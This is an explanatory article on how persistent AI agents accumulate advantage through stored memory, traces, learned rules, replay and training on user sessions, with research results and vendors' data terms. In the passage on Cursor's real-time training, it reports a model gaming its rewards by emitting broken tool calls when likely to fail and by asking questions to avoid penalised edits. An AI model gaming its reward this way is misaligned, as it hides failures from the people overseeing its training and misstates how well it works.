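# How persistent AI agents build up advantage through memory, learned procedures, delegated authority and background work

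## What persistent agents are and what it means for advantage to compound

A persistent AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools and carries stored state from one task to the next. The tools let it send email, query a database or fill in a web form. The stored state can include notes on earlier work, written procedures, permissions and a schedule, so the agent can resume on Thursday the work it left on Monday. Meta and OpenAI both began offering such agents to consumers in September 2026. Much of the interest in them comes from the idea that they become more useful the longer they work in one place, and that each gain may help produce others.

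### From chatbot to persistent agent

The simplest starting point is a chatbot that forgets. At its center is a base model: a trained language model whose numerical parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed while people use it. A user types a question, the model produces an answer, and when the conversation ends nothing in the model has changed. The next conversation starts exactly where the first one did. (Many chatbots now save a few facts about their users, so the pure case is getting rare.)

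An agent can use tools to act, whereas a chatbot mainly responds. In the Associated Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that helps draft an email and an agent that could in theory receive a coworker's note, work out a reply and send it. But tools alone do not make an agent persistent. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026), a technical report on an experimental agent system, describes many current agents as "session-bounded", meaning that they call their tools and respond, and then the system discards the context or compresses it heavily. Such an agent can work on a piece of software for six hours and start the next job with no trace of the last. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* separates long-running execution, where a process runs for hours or days, from persistent agency, where an identity outlasts any single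 task, though the two often blur in practice.

The harness carries an agent's work over from Monday to Thursday. It is everything around the base model: instructions, memory, reusable procedures, tools and the code that runs them. The harness saves a record of the work and later puts the relevant parts into the model's input. Brady's system keeps ten stores on disk, including a narrative of events, a set of facts, a file of past problems with their solutions, and a list of planned tasks. Before each cycle of work, a program selects material from these stores to fill a block of at most 8,000 characters by default (about three pages). Brady ran one copy for 23 days with a single operator, and it kept track of ongoing work across email and a web interface. Brady presents the deployment as an illustration rather than proof, and one agent with one user is hardly enough evidence for more than that.

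Agents that companies call "always-on" only seem that way to the user. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes an agent that is idle most of the time and wakes for short runs. In each run, an event arrives, the agent does the task, and it saves information about what happened. The run takes place inside a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls. *Long-running agents*, the documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts such systems, explains that saved data and schedules survive a shutdown, but variables in working memory and open network requests do not. Stored state is therefore whatever the harness has put into lasting storage before the machine shuts down.

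### Five parts and one working day

Anthropic's guide names five parts that turn an ordinary agent into an always-on one: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. In an invented example of how these parts work, a company that makes bakery ovens uses a persistent agent for the first pass over invoices from its sixty or so suppliers. The agent can read the shared accounts mailbox, look up purchase orders and enter draft bookings in the accounting system. It cannot make payments, and the accounts clerk has to approve any email to a supplier before the agent sends it.

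At 7:40 on Monday a sheet-metal supplier sends an invoice. The mail system writes an event to the event inbox, and a worker program picks it up and starts a run. Anthropic warns that if every source called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. With the inbox, a second invoice that arrives at 7:41 waits in a list.

The harness now searches the agent's memory and finds a note from March that this supplier bills freight on a separate line, which the purchase orders leave out, and that the clerk accepts freight up to €150. Today's freight is €90. With the invoice, the order and the note in its input, the base model matches the two documents and drafts a booking. Without the note, it would probably have reported a mismatch, and the clerk would have explained the freight line again.

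What the agent can do with that draft depends on its permissions. It can save the draft without approval, cannot pay it, and needs approval to send the supplier a query. xAI, which sells agents called Bots, gives users the buttons "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny" for such requests. Choosing "Always allow" can save a rule that turns a single approval into a standing permission, which lets the agent take a whole class of actions without asking each time.

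When the clerk sits down at nine, the outbox has one message for her with eleven drafts attached. She corrects one because the agent had booked a delivery of pallets to production, and pallets belong to warehousing. Her correction goes into the event inbox like any other event, starts a short run and ends up as a new note in memory.

At two in the morning, one of the timers starts the agent, which compares the month's supplier statements with the bookings and finds that a supplier promised a credit note but never sent it. The agent drafts an email requesting the credit note. It doesn't have permission to send the email, so the draft stays in the outbox until the clerk comes in.

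### Agents already in use

Consumer products of 2026 do much the same for private life. Meta launched Muse on September 8 for adults in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. Hindustan Times' *‘Works 24/7 to get things done’* reports that Muse checks back with the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before sending an email or buying something. The article also reports that Muse can later use a detail the user mentioned only once.

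OpenAI followed on September 29 with agents it calls dots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as agents with their own cloud computer that "keep making progress between conversations". OpenAI first offered them to subscribers on two of its more expensive plans, then extended them to its Plus plan worldwide on December 2. In an example of the intended work from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. A dot with no assignment does its own research through the connected apps, but only in a read-only mode. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a dot in that mode cannot send messages, change content or control the browser on its own initiative.

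Google also had a persistent agent, Gemini Spark, by October 2, when Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* compared the three. Spark works in the background across Gmail, Docs and Sheets, even when the user's device is locked or switched off. For example, it can follow a standing instruction to collect information from email into a spreadsheet. Google says Spark asks for confirmation before spending money or sending email.

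These are mostly the companies' descriptions of their own products, and the early record is more mixed. Shivam notes that Meta was testing human contractors for phone calls that Muse could not complete. A user's permission also does not oblige other companies to give the agent access, and Shivam notes that Amazon had blocked Muse from its marketplace as an unauthorized agent.

Anthropic attributes the many launches in one autumn to falling costs and to better judgment in recent models, above all about when to check in with the user. By Anthropic's own figures, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on a single benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. Cost matters a great deal for an agent that runs many times a day, often when there is nothing to do.

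### The update rule

On Tuesday morning the invoice agent has the same base model as on Monday, the same tools, and one more note about pallets. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, give a compact formula for this kind of change:

c(t+1) = f(c(t), H(t))

The variable t counts tasks, c(t) is the harness at task t, and H(t) is the experience up to and including that task. Each entry in H holds the task, everything the agent did in response, and a reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure in the paper's experiments. The function f is whatever procedure turns the harness before a task and the experience so far into the harness after it.

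The model's weights do not appear in the formula because they stay frozen. Chen and colleagues explain that retraining a large model after every session is far too expensive, and that training it further on a handful of recent cases tends to damage its general abilities. Adding a note costs almost nothing and takes effect at the next task.

In their experiments, f is an algorithm. One version stores lessons from past tasks and retrieves the most similar one, another rewrites a section of the agent's instructions, and a third lets a coding agent edit the whole workspace, including the control code. In an office, people do part of what f does. A clerk who clicks "Always allow" changes the harness, just as the agent does when it saves a note. She does this at her own pace and for her own reasons, so an account of how fast such agents improve has to include decisions like hers.

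The weights also change when the vendor releases a new base model, and part of the old harness can then become unnecessary. AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime* describes a case from Anthropic's engineers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of text it could process at once, so the engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer useful. The note about freight charges would still have been useful after that change, since it concerns a supplier and not a weakness of the model.

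### Three things called advantage

People who discuss these agents use "advantage" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One kind of advantage is better results on a task. Chen and colleagues measure this by subtracting the agent's accuracy with its original harness from its accuracy with the updated one, on tasks set aside for testing. The base model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, stays the same, so any difference comes from the harness. They ran the agent through four streams of 100 to 200 training tasks, which included database questions, requests that required calls to other software, and simulated science experiments. The kind of task changed during each stream. By the end of a stream, the three methods had gained 1.4, 2.5 and 3.7 percentage points on average. In the stream where the only change was moving between three databases, the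 gains disappeared, with results between −1.7 and +0.3 points.

Those numbers are small, and they come from a hard test. The streams shifted by design, and the agent learned only whether it had passed or failed. Feedback such as "Pallets belong to warehousing" contains far more information than a failing score. An agent that handles one company's invoices for a year might gain much more, but we can't tell from this experiment.

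Advantage can also mean more work done at the same quality. If the clerk used to process 40 invoices a day and the agent drafts 200 a night, both with a 2% error rate, output has risen fivefold without the agent learning anything. The company also has four wrong drafts to catch each night, where it used to have fewer than one a day. These gains in output come from longer hours and wider permissions, and they can begin as soon as someone changes a setting.

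Advantage can also mean a lead over rivals. If a competing oven maker installs the same agent a month later, and that agent learns its suppliers' habits equally fast, both companies save money and the first is ahead by a month's worth of notes. For the lead to last, the first company needs something that the second cannot readily buy or relearn. A lead for the company that makes an agent is also different from a lead for the agent's owner. The Indian Express cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research firm, that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. That is some evidence about Meta's position against OpenAI, although downloads don't measure regular use, but it is not evidence that any owner of a Muse agent has got ahead of a rival.

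### Adding and compounding

Any of these advantages can grow in two ways. In the first, gains add up without making later gains easier to get. Suppose the invoice agent learns one new rule about a supplier every week, and each rule saves the clerk ten minutes a week from then on. After twenty weeks she saves 200 minutes a week, but the twenty-first rule takes as long to learn as the first. A chart of the total time saved since the beginning would curve upward even though the agent learns at a steady pace, so someone could easily mistake the curve for compounding.

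Gains compound when earlier ones raise the rate of later ones. Suppose the first twenty rules make the drafts so reliable that the clerk hands over the foreign suppliers as well. The agent now sees twice as many invoices, receives twice as many corrections, and learns two rules a week instead of one. If she hands over more work because of those rules, the rate rises again. This process can stop at any step. She may decide to hand over only the domestic suppliers, the foreign invoices may contain nothing new, or she may not have time to correct twice as many drafts.

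The update rule does not determine which kind of growth will occur. Its formula includes the old harness, so each version builds on the one before, but this is also true of an agent that adds one rule a week forever. For growth to compound, a better harness must also lead to larger or faster improvements. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post for dots, says that the longer people work with a dot, the more it learns about their preferences, their way of thinking and the quality they expect. That would also be true of an agent that learned one preference a week and never got any faster at it.

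## Traces: the records of work and what is made from them

An agent can learn only from work that left a record. A trace is the record of one run: the messages, tool calls and results, any corrections from people, and the outcome. Developers often keep it as an append-only log, in which software adds entries at the end and never changes old ones. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes such a log for the company's hosted agents. The log contains every model call, tool call and result, so a developer can reconstruct a whole run.

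Work also leaves behind products such as bookings, documents, code and closed tickets. These stay in the company's ordinary systems, where agents read them in later runs. When the invoice agent checks how the company booked earlier pallet deliveries, it may find its own old drafts.

The pallet invoice that the clerk corrected on Monday could have left a trace like this (invented and shortened):

| Time | Entry in the log | What it can teach |
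|---|---|---|
| 08:12:04 | An invoice for €640 arrives from a pallet supplier | The input for a later test |
| 08:12:06 | A memory search for this supplier finds no notes | Where the agent had to guess |
| 08:12:09 | The purchase order lookup returns 40 pallets for €640, ordered by the production manager | A likely reason for the wrong guess |
| 08:12:15 | The agent saves a draft booking to production | The decision to judge |
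| 09:06:30 | The clerk changes the booking to warehousing and writes "Pallets belong to warehousing" | The right answer and a general rule |
| 09:06:50 | The clerk approves the draft | Weak evidence that the amount and tax code were right |

The correction is more useful than everything else in the table because it also applies to the next pallet invoice. The approval is harder to interpret, since the clerk may have checked the tax code or looked only at the line she changed. If an auditor finds a wrong tax code next year, the finding will probably be recorded in a letter and not in the trace, which will still end with an approval.

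### Recovery, audit and tests

The simplest use of a trace is to resume work after a crash. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept the log in the same container (a sealed-off software environment) as the agent, so the session was lost if the container failed. The engineers then moved the log outside the container. Now, when a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. If the invoice agent's harness fails at 08:12:12, its replacement already has the purchase order and only needs to draft the booking.

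If the agent saves a booking but crashes before logging it, it may book the same invoice again after restarting. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a design in which the log entry comes before any effect that the software cannot undo. A crash can then leave an entry for a booking that never happened, but a check against the accounting system can catch this.

The same design supports strict audits. Agents cannot edit the project directly. They propose changes in a fixed format, and an ordinary program checks, logs and applies each one, then updates a summary of the project. An auditor can rebuild the summary from the first log entry onward and compare the two versions by their hashes, short codes computed from the contents. In the larger of two case studies, four agents worked on a clinical dashboard for about 15 hours, and the two versions matched when 31 of 50 tasks were finished.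 The match shows that the log accounts for the recorded state of the project, but not that the dashboard is good software.

That log held only 86 events in about 15 kilobytes, because it mainly recorded who took and finished each task. A log of every model call grows much faster. Anthropic's engineers note that long tasks often exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. A harness can summarize or drop older entries, but it is hard to know which details a later step will need. The engineers therefore keep the complete log and let the agent fetch parts of it, such as the events just before a given action, though the agent still has to look in the right place.

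A trace can also be used as a test. The company uses the pallet invoice and purchase order as the input and "warehousing" as the right answer. Before it switches to a new base model, it runs the agent on a hundred such cases and counts the errors. To measure how well the new model guesses without help, it also has to restore the agent's memory to its state at 8:12 on Monday, because the note about pallets now contains the answer. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) describes a research system that takes this precaution. It restores observations, tool access and memory to the chosen point, and holds the model, inputs and resource limits fixed when it compares two harnesses.

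### Trying a new strategy on old work

A test like this still needs a fresh run of the agent for every case. Replay avoids these runs by looking up stored outcomes. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and two universities, uses replay for agents that search for better programs or mathematical constructions over hundreds of attempts.

In the system, a discovery agent makes an attempt and an evaluator scores it. Each attempt either continues an earlier one or starts afresh, so the record forms a tree. A separate piece of code, the exploration policy, decides which attempts to continue, how many to run in parallel and when to stop. Only this policy changes, while the base model and the evaluator stay fixed.

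After a round of real work, the system stores the finished tree. A new policy then starts at the root and sees nothing else. When it chooses an attempt to continue, the simulator reveals the next recorded attempt and its score, without calling the discovery agent. The system tries each policy at five budget settings and computes a replay score for each tree:

V = (1/B) · Σ [a(j) − a(j−1)] · [B − n(j)] − penalty

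B is the number of recorded attempts. The index j runs over the settings that no other setting beats on both number of calls and quality, ordered from fewest calls to most. At setting j, the policy makes n(j) calls, and a(j) is its best result as a share of the best in the tree, with a(0) set to zero. The penalty is larger for policies that make their calls one after another. Suppose a tree has 100 attempts, and a policy reaches 80% of the best result after 20 calls and the full result after 60. Before the penalty, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. A policy that finds nothing until the hundredth call scores zero.

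A second agent rewrites the policy several times and tests every version on all stored trees. The version with the highest average score directs the next round of real work, which adds another tree. The old policy is always among the candidates, so its replacement cannot have a lower average score on the stored trees, though it can still do worse on new work.

The paper's headline figure of up to 162 times fewer agent calls comes from a search for a fast solver for the lasso, a statistical method. Dream-RSI made 317 calls in this search, while an earlier system, SimpleTES, made 51,200, but the two systems used different base models. Zheng and colleagues also ran their own system with a fixed policy. Compared with that version, Dream-RSI made only about 1.7 times fewer calls, with 317 against 550 using Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1,879 against 3,200 using Gemini 3.7 Flash. These counts exclude the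 calls used to rewrite the policy. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average running time of the resulting solver fell from 3,587 to 2,931 milliseconds, but only because of one large dataset, and the solver was slower on the other five. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was faster on five of the six.

Whether old traces stay useful as new ones arrive matters more for compounding. On one task involving code for graphics chips, replay over the full history achieved a performance of 1.90, compared with 1.59 when the system used only the latest round. The full-history version also made 786 calls, compared with 430, so the extra search may explain part of the difference.

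Replay cannot show what would have happened on a path nobody took. *DiscoveryRSI* requires either a recorded continuation or a new run from a compatible state. In *Dream-COP* (2026), which applies replay to combinatorial optimization, a request with no recorded continuation returns nothing and still uses up a step. This is a serious limit for the invoice agent, because its trace has only one draft and one correction, whereas a search leaves a tree of attempts. If the company wonders whether the agent should have emailed the pallet supplier first, it can't find out from the log, because the supplier never received an email. Replay suits work in which an agent tries the same problem many times and a program can score each attempt, and a lot of office work has neither feature.

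### Moving experience into the weights

A harness can distill traces into notes or written procedures without changing the model's weights. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the experience into the weights. It files each trace under a skill, with its outcome and source, which may be the agent itself or a stronger teacher model. A skill qualifies for training once the agent performs it well enough or once the store holds at least two traces of the teacher performing it successfully. Training then adjusts an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make the model more likely to take the recorded actions in the recorded situations.

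After training, the system keeps the traces while it tests each skill. It compares the trained model without stored traces to the original model with them, using examples it held back for this purpose. If the trained model keeps up with the original and clears a minimum score, the system archives that skill's traces and stops retrieving them.

Across six benchmarks, the full method scored 3.1 to 8.4 percentage points higher than the same base model with stored traces and frozen weights. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 82.1% to 90.3%. The trained model reached 85.1% without retrieved traces, so training helped and the traces were still useful afterward. In a separate test with 600 records for answering questions, three of five skills passed the check. After the system archived 331 of the records, its F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answers,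 fell from 71.1 to 70.9. When the researchers archived almost everything right after training, the score fell to 66.8.

These results come from small models with about eight billion parameters. In the test with 600 records, 584 came from the benchmark's official training answers, so the test is weak evidence of how much an agent could absorb from a year of its own office work.

### Who learns from a trace

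Who benefits from the clerk's correction depends on where it goes. If it stays in her own agent's memory, only she benefits. If the company's agents share a memory, her colleagues at a second plant benefit too. The vendor that runs the agent can do little with a rule about one company's pallets. But if thousands of clerks correct the cost center and leave the tax code unchanged, the vendor can improve how its product handles cost centers for every customer, including the oven maker's competitors. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, notes that two companies with the same base model could have very different stores of experience, but that research has not yet shown this experience to be a defensible advantage.

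OpenAI launched Presence in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Companies use it to run agents for customer service and internal work, and both the companies and OpenAI learn from the same sessions. Sessions and handoffs to human staff show where an agent falls short. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigates these problems and proposes updates, and the company's team can test each update against the version in use before approving it. On OpenAI's own phone support line, handoffs fell by 15 percentage points in ten days with this process. OpenAI's launch team also worked on the line during that time, and OpenAI reports no comparison without the process, so the traces may account for only part of the drop.

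OpenAI also says that "generalized insights from every deployment" feed its research and improve the product for all customers. It doesn't explain in the announcement how these insights differ from customer content. The difference matters because OpenAI promises, in a 2025 copy of its services agreement, not to use customer content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees.

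Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, trains its Composer model on live user sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. They collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from user interactions, convert users' reactions into rewards, adjust the model's weights, run tests and release the new version. In a comparison with the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

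Their account also shows that a model can learn bad habits when outcomes are wrong or missing. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to produce a broken call when it was likely to fail, because the failure then never counted against it. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers fixed both problems by changing the rewards. An invoice agent could learn a similar habit if its training counted errors in drafts but ignored the invoices it passed to the clerk without drafting.

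### What contracts and settings allow

Whether a vendor may train on traces depends largely on the product and the plan. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24 it would train on Free, Pro and Pro+ users' interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. According to a separate GitHub post, the data can include suggestions a user accepted or changed, the surrounding code, and ratings. The Business and Enterprise plans are exempt.

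Atlassian's software holds the tickets and documents that many agents read. Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* sets out rules that took effect on August 17, 2026. Atlassian removes names and email addresses from customer data and aggregates it before using it to improve its products for all customers. By default, it includes page text and ticket comments from customers whose highest plan is Free or Standard, though every customer can opt out. Only Enterprise customers can opt out of sharing metadata, such as the complexity of a page or common search phrases.

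The large AI companies' terms for business customers limit training on customer data more strictly. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that the company does not train on business data by default, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* rules out training on retained API data without express permission. An oven maker on a business plan can therefore usually keep its traces out of training, while a freelancer on a cheap plan may first have to find the setting that does this.

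Control over training does not determine how long the records are kept. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its hosted agents until the customer deletes them. Some customers can arrange for Anthropic to store no prompts or responses, but that arrangement excludes these agents unless the customer hosts them. Anthropic also requires 30 days of retention for its strongest models so that it can monitor for safety threats that show up only when it analyzes several exchanges together.

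Deleting a record can also leave copies behind. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, keeps its own transcript of the conversations it works in. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, deleting a message or file in Slack, including a guest's message, does not remove it from a transcript that already includes it. Transcripts do not expire automatically during the current beta test.

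Such records can conflict with privacy law. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, points to the principles of data minimization and purpose limitation in the European Union's data protection regulation. The first limits personal data to what a purpose requires, and the second restricts its use for other purposes. A complete trace is hard to reconcile with either principle, because much of its value comes from uses that nobody had planned when the agent did the work.

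Yang and colleagues warn that once a vendor has trained a model on a trace, deleting the trace from the store does not remove what the model learned from it. The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reports that Atlassian has promised to retrain its models when a customer opts out.

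## Memory: how past work becomes local knowledge

An agent can't reread a year of traces before it books an invoice, so its harness keeps a memory store of short notes and rules that the agent can search in later runs. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memories of events, facts and procedures. The clerk's correction on Monday is an event, and "pallets belong to warehousing" is a fact that the agent can draw from it. Procedures often become skills, longer written instructions that the agent loads when a task needs them.

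### From a finished run to a stored rule

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a full cycle of writing, using and correcting such rules. Its system, Spark, is a memory server that many agents can share. If the invoice agent used Spark, the cycle would begin after the clerk corrected the pallet booking.

The agent starts by reflecting on the finished run. The harness shows it the whole exchange, the verdict and the correction, and prompts it for one rule that would have led to the right result. The harness doesn't store lessons the agent tries to save during a run, because the agent may be confidently wrong at that point.

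The rule's WHEN part describes the situation, including a detail that distinguishes it from similar ones, and its THEN part gives the exact action. A program compares the rule with the correction and refuses to save the rule if a decisive value is missing, such as the name of the cost center. An agent that knows only that it failed may write a warning against what it did, but must not guess the right answer. The agent writing a rule also attaches a question that a later agent might ask, such as "Which cost center do pallets belong to?", and Spark relies mainly on this question when it searches.

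Spark then checks whether the store already contains the same advice. If it does, Spark adds the new case to the existing rule as evidence, so ten corrections about pallets don't produce ten competing rules. When the next pallet invoice arrives, the agent searches the store, and Spark ranks the results by relevance and earlier ratings.

After that run, the agent rates the rules it retrieved. Its instructions are to base the ratings on the outcome, so a rule that supported a failed action counts as wrong even if it sounds sensible. Background programs delete stale rules, reconcile conflicting ones and combine related ones into broader rules. In the experiments, no person edited the store.

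### Rules as local priors

The invoice agent's rule from Monday might read: "WHEN a supplier invoices pallets THEN book them to warehousing, even if production ordered them." Two weeks later, another supplier invoices €480 for pallets that the production manager ordered. In many companies the department that orders something also pays for it, so the base model would probably book them to production. With the rule in its input, the agent drafts the booking correctly the first time. The rule acts as a local prior, an expectation learned from past work at one workplace that shapes the agent's first draft. At a company that books pallets to production, the same rule would cause errors.

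It can also cause errors at the oven maker. The following month, the company buys twelve heat-treated pallets to ship ovens to a customer in Canada. These pallets leave with the ovens, so their cost belongs to the customer's order. The agent sees the word "pallets", finds the rule and books them to warehousing. Without the rule, it might have noticed the customer's order number on the purchase order.

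Spark's instructions cover cases that look alike but need different treatment. The agent merges the new rule into the old one so that the two don't compete: "WHEN a supplier invoices pallets: IF the purchase order names a customer order THEN book them to that order; IF it does not THEN book them to warehousing." Deleting the old rule would be a mistake, because if one pallet invoice in twenty is for export, the old rule is still right 95% of the time.

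In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in agents that use websites. They looked at tasks that an agent completed without stored lessons but failed with them. On a simulated shopping site, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the base model, 32% of these failures came from assumptions that didn't fit the page. In another 45%, the lessons drew the agent away from what the user wanted, and in the rest the agent jumped to a conclusion without checking.

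### Dreaming in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. The model wrote a note only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." The notes also became outdated, so ChatGPT could keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past conversations and updates ChatGPT's memory without being asked. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* introduces a more capable version that also revises memories as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, and specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up.

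OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026), a post by a software vendor, reports that OpenAI measured factual recall at 82.8%, up from 41.5% for the 2024 system. This is a large improvement in using facts about a person, but the score doesn't measure how much more work the person gets done. OpenAI also made it practical to offer the dreaming feature to free users by cutting the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth.

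### An experiment with 97 banking tasks

Tablan and his coauthors tested whether Spark's rules improve an agent's results on a task. In their benchmark, a language model plays a bank customer with a hidden goal. The agent talks to the customer and changes records in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. In every condition, the agent could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents, so any gain from memory came on top of ordinary document search.

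The agent attempted each task four times under three conditions. In one, it had no memory. In another, it had memory and was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded. In the last, it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Both conditions with memory started with an empty store, and the agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any.

In a second experiment, each model used the store that the other had built from corrections but could not change it. The table shows the average success rate over the four trials.

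| Memory | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Own store, verdicts only | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Own store, verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's finished store | 28.9% | 31.4% |

For Mistral Large, verdicts added 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2) and corrections added 10.6 (5.7 to 15.7). These averages include the first trial, when the store held nothing about the task. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first trial, 18 in the second, 16 in the third and 23 in the fourth, while the version without memory solved about six each time. Sonnet rose from 26 tasks to 48. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone.

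Verdicts led to fewer solutions than corrections did, but Mistral Large repeated them more reliably. After a success, it succeeded again on the next trial 88% of the time with verdicts, compared with 65% with corrections. Perhaps an agent can more easily repeat a solution it found itself than apply one it was given.

Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's store than with its own. Part of the difference comes from averaging across trials, since Sonnet's store was full from the start while Mistral Large's own was still filling. By its fourth trial with its own store, Mistral Large solved 23.7% of the tasks, much closer to the 28.9% it solved with Sonnet's. Sonnet's store also covered more tasks, because Sonnet had solved 62 while building it and Mistral Large only 32. Even Sonnet, the stronger model, gained 6.6 points from Mistral Large's notes. The two models had solved partly different tasks,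 so each store held something the other model lacked.

### Learning or stored answers

All three authors work at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, so they have a commercial interest in these results. They have released the test software and data for others to check. They ran each condition only once, so their intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not the variation between runs. The benchmark also always gave correct feedback, whereas a clerk may approve a booking without looking at the tax code.

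A more serious objection is that the agent may have stored the answers, since it attempted every task four times. Tablan and colleagues reply that it stored rules about situations. The simulated customer words things differently each time, and the agent has to recognize when a rule applies. They also point out that the rules helped a different model.

The reply about varied wording is somewhat convincing, but the one about transfer is weaker, because a list of answers to the 97 tasks would help any model that faced the same tasks. After a failure with corrections, the rule also had to contain the decisive values word for word, which is close to writing down the answer and when to use it.

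The first trial is a better test of whether lessons help on unfamiliar tasks, because by the last tasks the store already held lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had helped, the agent should have beaten the version without memory. It solved 9 tasks instead of 6 with Mistral Large and 26 instead of 22 with Sonnet, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks have too little in common for lessons to carry over, and acknowledge that the experiment doesn't measure performance on new types of task.

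This is still good news for the invoice agent, because the same sixty suppliers send similar invoices every month. It is weaker evidence for compounding, which would require lessons about one supplier to make the next one easier to learn.

### When the work changes

Chen and colleagues' three methods gained only 1.4 to 3.7 points on average when the kind of task changed. The researchers also measured how much the agent learned about each group of tasks and how much it lost while working on the others.

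Let A(t, k) be the accuracy on task group k after the agent has worked through t tasks, and B(k) its accuracy with the original harness. The agent practices group k in one block, which ends at task e(k), and the stream ends at task T. Then:

- Plasticity: P(k) = A(e(k), k) − B(k)
- Interference: I(k) = the average of max(0, B(k) − A(t, k)) over the checkpoints before block k begins
- Forgetting: F(k) = max(0, A(e(k), k) − A(T, k))
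- Stability: S = −(the average of I(k) + F(k) over all groups)

Plasticity is how much the agent gains from practicing a group. Interference is how much earlier lessons hurt its performance on a group it hasn't practiced yet, and forgetting is how much performance it loses on a group after moving on to another. A stability of zero means there was neither interference nor forgetting.

One stream had two groups of requests that used the same software. In the first, users left out necessary details, and the agent was supposed to ask for them. In the second, users supplied everything, and the benchmark penalized unnecessary questions. With the method that rewrites a section of the agent's instructions, accuracy on the first group rose by 15.5 points during practice. By the end of the second block, the gain had shrunk to 2.5 points, a loss of 13.0 points to forgetting. The rewritten instructions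 told the agent to act without asking, and its rate of asking for missing details on the first group fell from 29.8% to 11.2%.

Interference appeared in a longer stream that began with database questions. The agent wrote instructions to explore the data before answering. Chen and colleagues then tested it on requests with missing details, before it had practiced any of that kind. It tended to look things up instead of asking the user, and its accuracy was 6.8 points below where it had started.

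An agent that keeps its lessons in a searchable store avoids overwriting them, but the search can return the wrong lesson. Chen and colleagues' retrieval method always fetches the most similarly worded past case, even if none is relevant. The two groups of requests were worded too similarly for the method to separate them. By the end, for 52% of the test requests that called for a question, it retrieved a lesson from the group where asking was wrong. The gain on those requests fell from 12.5 to 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues call this retrieval collision. The Canadian pallets would cause the same problem, since the two kinds of invoice differ only in an order number.

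The methods that learned more also tended to lose more. Averaged over the four streams, rewriting the instructions had a plasticity of 6.2 points and a stability of −4.3, retrieval had 3.3 and −1.9, and the coding agent that edits the whole workspace had 2.2 and −2.1. The coding agent's losses would have been larger without a check that rejected many of its edits.

In the topic drift stream, which moved between three databases, rewriting the instructions first raised accuracy on a motor-racing database by 7.5 points. The gain disappeared as rules for the other databases took up more of the text, and accuracy ended 2.0 points below where it started. A bookkeeping firm that used one agent for several clients could have the same problem if it kept all their rules in one set of instructions.

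These results are more consistent with the banking experiment than they first appear. Mistral Large gained 3.9 points from verdicts alone, close to the best average gain here, though the benchmarks differ. The larger gains came when the agent received the right answers and then attempted the same tasks again.

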